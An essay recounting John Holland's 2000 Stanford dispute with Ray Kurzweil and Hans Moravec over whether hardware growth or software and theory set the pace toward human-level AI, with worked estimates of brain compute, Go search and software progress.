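# John Holland's dispute with Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec at Stanford in 2000

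## The 1999 forecasts and the Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford University, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". Two of the speakers, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, had each just published a book forecasting human-level machines, able to do the range of mental work a person can, within a few decades. They based the forecast mainly on the exponential growth of computing power. Another speaker, the computer scientist John Holland, agreed that such machines were possible but doubted the timetable, because he thought progress depended on software and on a theory of intelligence that nobody had yet worked out. Several of the dates Kurzweil and Moravec gave have since passed.

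### Kurzweil, Moravec and Holland

Kurzweil's commercial products already included a machine that reads print aloud for blind people, speech-recognition software, and electronic keyboards that imitate acoustic instruments. He had started four companies by the time his book came out. He won the 1999 National Medal of Technology, according to an MIT News report on a later debate in which he took the same side.

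Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. (Raj Reddy founded the institute, according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, although the symposium's announcement credits Moravec.) As a student at Stanford he had worked on the Stanford Cart, a camera-guided vehicle that in 1979 took about five hours to cross thirty metres of a cluttered room. The slow computers of the time were a large part of the reason. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a look back at his own forecasts, Moravec recalled that robotics researchers were still limited to about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second) in the mid-1980s, though the price of that much power had dropped from a million dollars to tens of thousands. Their computing power began to climb only around 1990. By the middle of the decade it had reached 100 MIPS, and robots began to do things like drive long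 distances at speed. This experience gave Moravec some reason to think hardware was the bottleneck.

Holland (1929–2015) was a generation older than Kurzweil and Moravec. He studied physics at MIT, worked at IBM, and received a doctorate in computer science in 1959. In *Adaptive Computation*, Stephanie Forrest and Melanie Mitchell (2016) call it arguably one of the world's first in the field. He served on the University of Michigan faculty for more than fifty years. When Phil Husbands interviewed him in 2006, Holland was professor of psychology and of electrical engineering and computer science.

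His best-known invention, from the 1960s, is the genetic algorithm, which searches for good solutions by imitating evolution. The program starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random strings of digits that encode something like the shape of a turbine blade. A fitness function scores each candidate. The program drops most of the low scorers, copies the high scorers, and makes new candidates by splicing together pieces of two survivors (recombination) and changing occasional digits at random (mutation). It then scores the new population and repeats the process. Holland argued that this works because good candidates contain building blocks, sets of traits that tend to raise the score, and recombination keeps trying those blocks in new combinations. In the ordinary version, a person writes the fitness function and so must at least know how to recognise a better answer.

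Holland was less interested in the applications than in a general theory of adaptation that would cover immune systems and economies as well as programs. Forrest and Mitchell, both former students of his, stress that he valued understanding a mechanism above fitting data. In their example, a statistical model can reproduce the stock market's booms and busts without representing the buying and selling that causes them. He would probably have been skeptical of a forecast made by extending a curve.

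### The hardware argument

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described a twenty-first century in which the difference between human and machine blurs. Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* described a similar future, reached through robotics. Both men used the same basic calculation. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, worked out how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought over the years, and extended that curve to find the year in which a cheap computer would match a brain.

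The curve starts from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in the mid-1960s that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. The law is now usually stated as a doubling about every two years, but speakers in 2000 used the name loosely to mean that computing power doubled every 18 months or so. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books, illustrated the law with his own experience of buying a much more powerful computer every few years for about the same price. He also quoted Kurzweil's count of about thirty-two doublings since the first working computers, which is an increase of roughly four billion times.

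Kurzweil expected Moore's law to run out by 2020, so he relied on a broader claim, his law of accelerating returns. It holds that technologies, especially computing, improve exponentially across successive kinds of hardware. He expected another technology to take over when flat silicon chips stopped improving, and three-dimensional chips were his first candidate.

For the brain's side of the comparison, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, the third chapter of *Robot*, started from the retina. He regarded it as the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina has about a million output fibres. Each one carries signals about edges or motion in its own patch of the image, and the whole retina gets through about ten images a second. A vision program, Moravec reckoned, needs about 100 instructions for a single detection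 of that kind. So a computer doing the retina's work would have to run at

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second,

which is 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiply again and the whole brain comes to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. In a paper from the same period, Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected hardware of that power in cheap machines in the 2020s.

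The last multiplication is the least certain step because it assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina does. Moravec called it risky. He had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the later figure.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying about 100 billion neurons by about 1,000 connections per neuron and about 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. He forecast that a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach that level around 2020, and that one costing the same in 2029 would match a thousand brains. A thousandfold gain in nine years means a doubling about every eleven months, much faster than Moore's law. He also expected machines to pass the Turing test routinely by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing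 with them by text could not tell them from people.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, if one calculation at a connection counts as one instruction. Moravec explained in his talk, which survives in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, that imitating the brain neuron by neuron gives the larger number. He preferred to replace a few hundred neurons at a time with the most efficient code that would do their job.

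A 200-fold disagreement changes these forecasts surprisingly little because they assume exponential growth. A factor of 200 is fewer than eight doublings, or roughly eight to fifteen years depending on the pace. Moravec told the Stanford audience that robots then had about 1,000 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take nearly seventeen doublings, which at 18 months each gives a date of 2025. Moravec (1994) had used a slower pace in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a thousandfold every twenty years, which gives about 2033. If his brain estimate were ten times too low, the date would be only five to seven years later.

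So disputing estimates of the brain's computing power is a weak objection. The more important step in the argument is from equal computing power to equal intelligence. A computer as powerful as a brain does nothing brain-like until somebody writes the program or finds a way for the machine to learn it. Moravec could compare nerve tissue with working code for the retina, but no such code existed for most of the other 99,999 retina-sized pieces of the brain. His figure of 100 million MIPS was what efficient programs would need if someone had them. In 1994 he had described the part of rational thought that artificial intelligence had so far imitated as "only about one millionth of the problem".

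Both forecasters considered how machines would get intelligent software as well as fast hardware. In the *Partisan Review*'s *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil granted that raw speed does not give a machine the subtlety and depth of human intelligence, and proposed to get the software by studying the brain and copying its methods. Moravec relied more on the historical record. He argued in his 1998 paper that artificial intelligence tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. In *Robot* he made the stronger claim that the growth of computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive. At Stanford he allowed thirty or forty years for robots to reach human-level reasoning over several generations, somewhat later than the forecast date for the hardware.

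Holland disagreed with Kurzweil and Moravec about whether software would keep pace with hardware. Moravec expected software to arrive soon after the machines that could run it, which would make the hardware curve a fair guide to when human-level AI will arrive. If software develops more slowly, the curve's crossing point marks only the year in which a person could buy hardware with the computing power of a brain, without the software to use it.

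### The afternoon at Stanford

In *Are Computers Approaching Human-Level Creativity?* (1997), Hofstadter had announced five public symposia at Stanford for that autumn. The reception of the new books prompted him to organise another in 2000. Serious newspapers had reviewed the books, often favourably, although he found their scenarios surrealistic and often shocking. The computer pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list three days before the event. Admission was free, and the programme ran from 1 pm to 5:30 pm, with the final third open to questions from the audience.

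The announcement lists four primary speakers: Kurzweil, Moravec, Holland, and Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. It also lists four panelists: Ralph Merkle, who worked on nanotechnology; Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*; Frank Drake, who headed the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence; and John Koza, who had invented genetic programming, an offshoot of Holland's method that evolves whole computer programs. Further down, it lists three main speakers and five panelists, so the line-up presumably changed late. Hofstadter moderated.

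The hall was full well before the start. One attendee drove 250 miles, took a seat at 11 am and stayed until 5:30. *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, that attendee's account in The Integrity Papers, puts the overflow crowd at 700 to 800.

Hofstadter told them that he had deliberately invited nobody who believes that intelligence requires a biological brain. He did not want to spend the afternoon on whether a machine could be conscious. Searle would have been an obvious choice to argue for the biological view, since he had argued in his review that a computer only manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it. Holland and the people he was debating all believed that human-level machines were possible, but he disputed when they would come and what would have to happen first.

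That was one of two arguments that ran through the day, and Koza leaned towards Holland's side. The other, over Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, took up much of the afternoon. Kelly went through Hofstadter's question word by word and concluded "no way". Kelly (2000) reasoned in *Spiritual Robots* that new species rarely displace old ones, and he expected machine minds to spread into many specialised niches in the same way.

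### What survives of the debate

Many people recorded the event. Spike Jones (2000), in *Re: Event on April 1*, reports overhearing beforehand that Hofstadter, who had planned to release a videotape himself, was uncomfortable with the number of video cameras and pocket recorders in the room. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, then released the symposium in instalments on its TechNetCast site. Hofstadter's introduction was online by 27 May, when Steven (2000), in *Stanford Spiritual Robots Webcast*, urged other readers to write in and demand the rest. By 21 June, the Stanford Channel was selling tapes, and Tripathi (2000), in *spiritual robots replace us?*, listed Holland's presentation among those online. The Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology group that Merkle belonged to, advertised the webcast in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* as the best academic debate on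 machine intelligence in years.

Much of this has since disappeared. A saved copy of Kelly's webcast page still has his transcript, but the video files have been replaced by error messages. Kelly later wrote up his talk as an essay, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* Moravec's talk survives as a transcript. No transcript or playable recording of Holland's talk has surfaced, so accounts of what he said that afternoon come from people who heard it. Hofstadter returned to the subject in an essay titled "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", published in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Booker, Forrest and colleagues, 2005), a volume on Holland's field.

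Holland probably spoke after hearing both Kurzweil and Moravec make their case, though listeners' accounts disagree about the order. The Integrity Papers account puts Holland third, before Moravec, while Tripathi lists the speakers as Kurzweil, Joy, Moravec, Holland and Kelly. The transcript of Moravec's talk supports Tripathi's order because it opens as a direct reply to Joy. Kelly's talk was part six of the webcast, which also fits if Hofstadter's introduction was part one.

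The same attendee reports Moravec as saying that computers had reached 10 MIPS and needed 1,000 or more to mimic organic capacities. In the transcript, Moravec says computers have already reached 1,000 MIPS, which he equates with the brain of a guppy. The attendee's account of Holland is friendly but vague. Holland reportedly spoke briefly and with good humour, and left the impression that talk of sentience in silicon was premature. The attendee acknowledges that Holland "didn't say those words, but his demeanor did."

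## Holland's case that software and theory set the pace

Holland's basic complaint was that software had not improved on a regular schedule, as computer hardware had for decades. In one report of the day, he says that software progress "has not followed Moore's law". Kurzweil had told the same audience that Moore's law, or something like it, does apply to software. In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, a long account posted to a mailing list three days later, Mike Linksvayer (2000) considered this claim the one valuable point in Kurzweil's talk because it runs against most people's intuitions, and he was eager to hear the reasoning behind it. Holland apparently wanted to hear it too, and asked Kurzweil about it later in the afternoon.

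It is hard to say who was right, because software has no natural unit to count, as chips do with transistors. A programmer can time how much faster a program does an old job, but it is much harder to graph progress when a program does a job that no program could do before. Human-level AI needed a great many programs that did new jobs.

Everyday experience in 2000 favoured Holland, although bloated operating systems aren't much evidence about how quickly researchers will learn to write intelligent programs. Joy drew howls from the crowd when he said the size of operating systems seemed to follow Moore's law while their function stayed fixed, according to a Wired report that Damien Broderick quoted on the same mailing list. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar complaint in John Brockman's collection *The Next Fifty Years* (2002), contrasting overstated claims about theoretical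 computer power with the disappointing performance of real systems.

### Go and exhaustive search

Holland also argued that a problem can grow faster than the machines built to solve it. His example was Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. He had long been interested in board games. When the website Edge asked for the most important invention of the past two thousand years, Holland (1999) chose them in *Board Games* because their simple rules generate a complex network of possibilities.

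The growth is easy to work out. Each point on the board is empty, black or white, so a board of n by n points has at most 3^(n×n) arrangements. Suppose the players switch from a 19-by-19 board to a 21-by-21 board:

21 × 21 − 19 × 19 = 441 − 361 = 80 extra points

3^80 ≈ 1.5 × 10^38 times as many arrangements

A computer that examines every arrangement would have to become 10^38 times faster to finish in the same time as before. That takes about 127 doublings of speed, or 190 years at 18 months each. At the pace Kurzweil forecast for the 2020s, a doubling every eleven months, it would take 116 years. Adding a single row and column to the standard board would require 93 years of progress at the 18-month rate.

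Exhaustive search solves a problem by examining every possibility, and faster hardware cannot make it practical without a method for judging which possibilities matter. Progress on small Go boards fits this. Researchers published the exact solution of the 5-by-5 board in 2003. Several years later, van der Werf and Winands reported in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* that they had reached only boards of 30 points. They did so by improving their program, which already skipped lines of play that could not affect the result.

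The calculation doesn't show that a better method would need much more hardware, or that nobody would find one. A person who moves from a 19-by-19 board to a 21-by-21 board doesn't need a larger brain, because they ignore nearly all the possible moves on both. Computers can also leave out most moves, as IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes. In 2009 a program called Fuego beat a world-class player without a handicap, though on a small board. It considered millions of moves each turn, far fewer than all the possible ones, and chose among them using random trials and statistics. It used almost no knowledge of Go strategy. Other programs later beat the human champions on the full board.

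Kurzweil and Moravec could have accepted all of this, since neither relied on exhaustive search. The Go example is a good argument against the view that speed can replace method, but it doesn't show how long researchers will take to find the methods.

One of the numbers attributed to Holland also looks wrong. A listener who commented on Slashdot, a technology news site, reported that he put Go about 10^30 above chess. *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* gives about 10^170 positions for Go and 10^50 for chess, a ratio of 10^120. The Go figure is reliable, since the computer scientist John Tromp calculated the exact number of legal positions in 2016, about 2.1 × 10^170. Estimates for chess vary more, and some are closer to 10^45, which would make the gap even larger.

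If Holland was comparing positions, the figure is too small by a factor of at least 10^90. The listener may have misheard, or Holland may have been comparing something else, such as sequences of moves. A Go player has about 250 legal moves on an average turn and a chess player about 35, so a program that looks 35 turns ahead has about 10^30 times as many sequences to consider in Go as in chess. Nobody recorded Holland giving that explanation. His argument holds either way, because even a factor of 10^30 is a hundred doublings, which would take 150 years at 18 months each.

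### Evolving the missing programs

If people could not write intelligent software, perhaps computers could evolve it. This would weaken Holland's position, because faster hardware can run evolution faster, so progress in hardware would then produce software too. The method would also be Holland's own. The subtitle of his article *Genetic Algorithms* describes programs that solve complex problems "even their creators do not fully understand". In *Out of Control*, Kelly quotes him as saying that evolution removes the need to specify a problem in advance.

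According to listeners, Holland told the Stanford audience that evolving a program requires a fitness function and a training environment, and that nobody knew how to specify either one for intelligence. This is compatible with what he had said before, because a fitness function only has to rank the candidates, not describe the best one. A simulator can rank turbine blades, but it is unclear what a simulator for intelligence should measure. Scoring chess games will produce a chess player, and scoring conversations may produce a program that is good at fooling the judge.

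The environment matters as much as the score. A simulated creature that can get all its food by moving towards light is under no pressure to evolve anything cleverer. According to *Adaptive Computation*, Holland saw adaptation as open-ended and was interested in how systems cope with continual novelty in their surroundings. A fixed test for that ability is difficult to write.

Koza had a separate worry about the amount of computation required. He had tried many times to evolve programs that reproduced some tiny piece of human perception or intelligence, perhaps one second's worth of brain activity. Each attempt needed about 10^15 operations, which took months on an ordinary PC. Linksvayer, who reports this, says he was fuzzy on the details. If the number is right, faster computers would help, so the problem fits better with Moravec's view that hardware was the bottleneck than with Holland's.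 Holland's difficulty would remain even on an infinitely fast computer, because it would still lack a way to determine which programs to keep.

Genetic algorithms had by then given little reason to expect an easy way around the need for advances in software and theory. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, concluded that they had "ended up playing only a modest role as design tools" in science and engineering. He was writing for a volume in Holland's honour, so he was unlikely to be hostile to the method.

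Still, Holland's argument has a gap. Natural evolution produced human intelligence without anyone specifying a fitness function for intelligence. It selected for survival and reproduction, and in some environments being clever helped. A researcher might therefore get intelligence by selecting for something simpler that happens to require it. Holland could reply that nobody knew which simple thing to select for, or how to build a rich enough environment. That was true in 2000, but this didn't establish how long researchers would take to find out.

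### The comparison with fusion power

Linksvayer also reports Holland's most general claim, that people understand very little about intelligence and won't get very far without much better theory. Holland compared the problem to fusion power. Governments had spent billions of dollars on fusion over five decades, and a working reactor would have been enormously useful, but they had little to show for it. He thought this was because the theory wasn't good enough. The comparison is an argument against the idea that enough money and motivation will produce the missing software.

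Holland was partly right that fusion lacked theory. Physicists did not have a good theory of turbulence in plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas that serves as the fuel. Heat escaped from the early machines much faster than simple theory predicted, and designers came to rely on formulas fitted to the results of earlier machines. But physicists already understood the basic reaction before the Second World War, and in 1957 John Lawson published the conditions for a reactor to produce more energy than it uses, in terms of the fuel's temperature, its density and how long it holds its heat.

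Progress in fusion also depended on money and engineering, since larger machines hold their heat better but can take decades to fund and build. The usual measure of that progress multiplies the plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, this product doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as Moore's law. In 1997 the JET reactor in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating.

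This history is inconvenient for both sides. Fusion researchers made thirty years of exponential progress without the theory Holland thought they needed, mostly by building bigger and better machines, but they still had no power station at the end of it. Someone who extended the curve would have predicted the physics fairly well but got the date of the first commercial reactor wrong. Kurzweil and Moravec risked a similar mistake with their hardware curve.

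Fusion researchers could use Lawson's conditions to tell how far they had to go. Holland's point is stronger for artificial intelligence, because researchers there had no agreed measure of the distance to a human-level machine.

But people often build things before they have a theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics. Someone in the Stanford audience mentioned a robot that could walk using only twelve transistors in an analog feedback circuit, while robots with powerful digital computers had great trouble walking. That example supports Holland against the hardware argument, because a clever design replaced a lot of computing. It gives less support to his claim about theory, because the robot's builder needed a good idea about walking, which a person can have without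 a general theory.

### Thirty-year predictions

Holland held that a prediction looking thirty years ahead will fail unless it rests on a strong theory, by which he meant principles firm enough to support long-range prediction, as Maxwell's equations do in electromagnetism. In his essay "What Is to Come and How to Predict It", published in Brockman's 2002 collection, he warned that prediction is hazardous wherever complex adaptive systems are involved. These are systems, such as economies and presumably technology, whose many parts keep adjusting to one another.

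Edge's *Predicting the Future* lists failed predictions such as the paperless office, flying cars, space colonies, and artificial intelligence researchers' decades of promising "human equivalence in ten years". These failures don't establish a rule unless someone also counts the predictions that succeeded.

Moore's law itself is the most obvious example of a successful extrapolation. Gordon Moore had a few years of data and no theory that required the trend to continue. In his 1965 paper, which *Anticipating the singularity* (2008) quotes, he expected the pace to hold for at least ten years and predicted 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. The trend was still roughly intact after more than forty years. In 2000, Kurzweil and Moravec were relying on an extrapolation that had already held for more than thirty years.

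On closer inspection it did not pass Holland's test so cleanly. Moore's original doubling time was twelve months, and he later revised it to about twenty-four. Over thirty years the difference is very large:

doubling every 12 months: 2^30 ≈ 1 billion times

doubling every 24 months: 2^15 ≈ 33,000 times

Moore was careful to project his original rate only ten years ahead. Someone in 1965 who extended that rate to thirty years would have expected a billionfold improvement by 1995. At the slower rate, it would have arrived around 2025. The forecast would have been right that growth was exponential, but wrong by thirty years about when a particular level would arrive. Kurzweil and Moravec were forecasting that kind of date.

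Moore's law also had more support than the past trend alone. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained how engineers could shrink a transistor and make it faster without making the chip run hotter. Chip companies then planned their products around the expected pace, which helped to sustain it. Artificial intelligence had no comparable method in 2000, and no schedule that every laboratory was trying to meet. I think Moore's law is a partial exception to the rule that doesn't extend easily to software.

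Even a strong theory rarely gives dates for inventions. Maxwell's equations implied in the 1860s that radio waves exist, and Heinrich Hertz produced them some twenty years later, but the equations could not be used to predict when people would be able to buy a radio. Technological forecasters almost never have what the rule requires.

The rule also applies to pessimists. If nobody has a theory of intelligence, nobody can calculate whether human-level machines will arrive by 2030. The rule therefore justifies a wide range of possible dates. To argue that the machines would probably arrive late, Holland had to depend on his other points about slow software, the missing fitness function and the experience with fusion.

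### Which date Holland rejected

Accounts differ on the date Holland was arguing against. According to one report, he doubted that intelligent machines would arrive by 2100. A commenter wrote that he was talking about the next thirty years, and later summaries say mid-century. The event's publicity also varied. The title was a question about 2100, while the question in *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, the announcement Callison-Burch sent to Slashdot, was about "the next few decades". The webcast notice that the Foresight Institute passed on referred to the coming century.

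The forecast in dispute was most likely thirty years. In the transcript of his talk, Moravec says that all the speakers had been using a time scale of about thirty or forty years. Linksvayer says that Holland was highly skeptical of Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions, and describes their disagreement as one between rapid and slow development. Holland's own rule also uses a period of thirty years. "Mid-century" is probably a loose version of the same forecast, since forty years from the symposium would be 2040.

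The report that mentions 2100 may have taken the year from the title. Holland could well have doubted a confident prediction for 2100, but a firm denial would have been a hundred-year forecast without a strong theory, which his rule forbids. The accounts agree that he thought machine intelligence was eventually possible. SpaceDaily's *Can Sentient Machines Evolve* (2003) similarly quoted him as believing that computer sentience was possible but not near, and he gave no date.

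## How Kurzweil and Moravec replied, and the exchange up to 2015

Holland asked why anything like Moore's law should hold for software. According to one listener, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools, the programs that programmers use to write, test and reuse code. These tools save time on work programmers already know how to do, but they don't supply new methods. They may still help researchers look for new methods, because someone who can build a prototype in a week instead of a month can try about four times as many ideas.

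Jeff Davis, explaining the joke about operating systems to Broderick on the mailing list, wrote that Hofstadter had also asked Joy whether software was adequate for machine intelligence. In Davis's paraphrase, Joy answered "A bigger pile of the same crap", which Davis took as a dig at Microsoft, a rival of Joy's company. Wired had printed the politer remark about size and function, and treated it as comic relief. Joy makes the same complaint in both versions, but if Davis remembered the question correctly, the panel was then discussing Holland's problem and not just the annoyances of desktop computers. Neither version includes a reply from Kurzweil or Moravec.

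### Running a future program on an old computer

Someone asked Kurzweil and Moravec whether people a hundred years later, if they knew how to create machine intelligence, could run it on a computer from 2000. Both men seemed to think not, because those computers were too slow and had too little storage.

If Kurzweil and Moravec were right, researchers would have had to wait for better computers even if they had a complete theory of intelligence. If not, the hardware was already good enough and only the program was missing, which is close to Holland's view.

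The listener who reported this accepted the point about storage but not the one about speed. He thought an intelligent program on a very slow computer should simply be very slow. In principle he was right, because with enough memory and time one computer can carry out any other computer's program. Moravec's own figures for the brain and for a robot of 2000 give the delay:

100 million MIPS ÷ 1,000 MIPS = 100,000

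1 second of thought × 100,000 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

An hour's conversation would take more than eleven years. With Kurzweil's larger estimate for the brain, one second of thought would take about seven and a half months.

Such a program would be useless in a robot, but it would still prove that people had lacked the knowledge rather than the machine. Moravec could have made a better case for speed by pointing out that slow computers slow down research. Nobody can develop a program by trial and error if each second of its behaviour takes a day to compute. He knew this from the Stanford Cart, whose five-hour crossings allowed perhaps two runs in a working day. This is a good argument that hardware affects how quickly researchers find new methods, but it doesn't establish that more trials will be enough to find them.

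Kurzweil had a stronger reply to Koza, who had estimated that evolving a program for one "brain second" took about 10^15 operations. That number lies between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of how many operations a brain does in a second, but they were counting the operations needed to run a program, while Koza was counting those needed to find one. Kurzweil pointed out that somebody has to find the program only once and can then copy it freely, as his company did with speech recognition. If a million people use the program, Koza's 10^15 operations come to a billion per person, which a 1,000-MIPS computer can do in one second.

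This doesn't answer Holland's objection that intelligence has no obvious measure of success to use as a fitness function. Speech recognition has one, because a company can compare the program's output with what the speaker said and count the mistakes. Kurzweil also told the audience that he was evolving simulated stock traders by recombining the successful ones, and the measure there is presumably profit.

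### Moravec's generations of robots

Moravec probably spoke before Holland, so his talk contains no direct answer to Holland. He said his route to the software differed from Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain. He expected companies to sell simple robots, use the income to improve them, and repeat this for several decades.

Moravec started from the problem that research robots with two-dimensional maps could run down hallways but got lost or stuck about once a day, which was too often for a product. He estimated that with three-dimensional maps they would run for months between failures, and a robot with 1,000 MIPS and a couple of hundred megabytes of memory could build such a map about once a second. Earlier factory robots had sold poorly because a specialist had to install them. Cleaning robots had failed in the 1980s because it was cheaper to pay someone the minimum wage to push the machine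 than to pay a specialist to map every room.

Moravec expected the new maps to appear on factory vehicles within five years and in a robot vacuum cleaner before 2010. Larger household robots with arms would follow, and then four generations of what he called universal robots:

- The first generation, perhaps as early as 2010, runs a separate application program for each chore. He compared it to a lizard.
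- The second, about ten years later, learns by conditioning. It detects good and bad results and adjusts its actions. He compared it to a mouse.
- The third simulates its surroundings, including how people feel, so that it can rehearse an action before trying it.
- The fourth adds a reasoning program, which makes abstract plans and tests them in the simulation.

The robots of 2000 were still at the guppy level, and the whole sequence was to fill his thirty or forty years.

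This plan contains a possible answer to Holland. Engineers wouldn't need a fitness function for intelligence, because customers would select among robots by choosing which to buy. Moravec compared the process to the evolution of our ancestors. He told Joy that a company with a slightly better process grows at the expense of its competitors, and that people would sort through the possibilities partly by trial and error.

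But customers pay for clean floors, so the market rewards the cheapest robot that cleans them. When iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002, it had no camera or map and navigated largely by bumping into furniture. It succeeded commercially without the software that Moravec expected vacuum cleaner sales to fund.

The later generations have a different weakness. Moravec specified what their software would do but not how it would work. A simulator that can predict how people will feel about an action contains much of the intelligence he was trying to build. His schedule required engineers to find out how to build such software in about the time the hardware took to improve.

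### Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain

Kurzweil (2001) gave a much fuller answer on software in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* than he had on stage. He still proposed to copy the brain, but now explained how to scan one. He expected that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every relevant detail from close up.

Kurzweil argued that researchers could use brain scans to work out the methods of each region and write efficient programs that did the same job. His example was Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds in real time. Kurzweil wrote that such programs needed about a thousand times less computation than the neurons they replaced could theoretically perform.

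The other use was downloading, copying a person's neurons and their connections into a computer so exactly that it behaves like that person. Downloading matters more for the dispute with Holland because it might not require a theory of intelligence. Kurzweil thought the researchers would have to understand local processes in the brain, but not necessarily all the higher-level ones. Similarly, a person can copy a book in a language they don't read if they can recognise the letters.

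To show that the task was manageable, Kurzweil estimated how much information the brain's design contains. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, much of it repetitive. He reckoned that about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time, were enough to describe the brain's initial design. Experience then adds far more detail.

A short description can still be very hard to find. Kurzweil later used the Mandelbrot set as a comparison, because a formula of a few characters generates an endlessly detailed picture. A computer can easily draw the picture from the formula. Someone who had only the picture would have much more trouble recovering the formula, and people who study brain scans are in that position.

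Some evidence also counted against his claim that reverse engineering was running only slightly behind scanning. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a wiring diagram of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. Fifteen years later, researchers still couldn't reproduce the worm's behaviour from the diagram. It was already clear that a map of the connections was not enough, though better scans might have helped, because the diagram left out information such as the strength of each connection.

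Kurzweil more briefly mentioned another route, in which researchers could train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. This route needs no brain scan, and it requires a theory of learning more than a theory of everything a mind does.

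### Doubling times for software

In 2003 Holland put numbers on the gap between hardware and software. He said that hardware doubled in about 18 months, while software took at least 20 years. Over thirty years that gives:

hardware: 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20 doublings, or about 1,000,000 times

software: 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 doublings, or about 3 times

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, took up the same objection in a chapter replying to his critics, but he was answering Lanier, not Holland. Anderson (2003), in *Will science fix it for 'us'?*, a review of Brockman's 2002 collection, summarised Lanier's warning that people would end up on "the planet of the help desks" if processing power kept growing and software lagged behind. Holland's essay in the same collection was about broader social needs. According to Anderson, Holland considered prediction and planning the most socially important uses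 of computers. This is a little surprising, since Holland was so wary of long-range forecasts.

Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He said that three or four people on his current projects could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. Four people working for three months put in 12 person-months, while twelve people working for a year put in 144. That twelvefold gain over 25 years is a doubling about every seven years, which roughly fits his estimate.

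He also gave examples of better algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow. Between 1945 and 1985, mathematicians cut the number of operations needed to solve one type of equation on a three-dimensional grid by a factor of 300,000. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 2.2 years, not counting gains from faster hardware.

| | Doubling time | Gain over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Holland, software | 20 years or more | about 3 times at most |
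| Holland, hardware | 18 months | about 1 million times |
| Kurzweil, programmers' productivity | 6 years | 32 times |
| Kurzweil, the grid equation | 2.2 years | about 13,000 times |
| Kurzweil, hardware | 1 year | about 1 billion times |

The grid equation is a good counterexample to the idea that software barely improves. But mathematicians knew exactly what counted as a solution before they looked for a faster way to find one. The productivity figure also covers programs whose purpose and methods are known. Neither figure covers programs for new tasks, which were Holland's concern.

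Software falls further behind hardware on Kurzweil's own figures than on Holland's. If the productivity estimate is used to measure software progress, hardware improves about 33 million times as much as software over thirty years. On Holland's figures, the ratio is about 370,000. Kurzweil's rate for software was faster than Holland's, but so was his rate for hardware.

His best-known example from a commercial product was speech recognition:

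| | 1985 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Vocabulary (words) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Training by the user | 3 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Continuous speech | no | no | yes |

A dollar bought 10,000 times as many words of vocabulary in 2000 as in 1985. These programs also ran on hardware that, at 18 months per doubling, had improved a thousandfold, and a growing market probably helped to lower the price. The table therefore shows how much better the product became, but not how much of the gain came from software. Kurzweil had used the same figures in a discussion of inflation in the 2001 essay.

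He acknowledged that improvements in software were less predictable than those in hardware, and wrote that his forecast did not rely on continued gains in efficiency. It depended on copying the brain's methods and running them on fast computers. If that took longer than he expected, the growth in programmers' productivity would not obviously make up the delay.

### Fan-out and a theory of progress

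Holland's other objection in 2003 was about fan-out, the number of components that receive one component's signal. A logic gate on a chip usually feeds only a few others, while a neuron in the brain feeds a thousand or more. Holland had long worked on related questions. His 1959 doctoral thesis was about logical networks whose signals can loop back to where they started.

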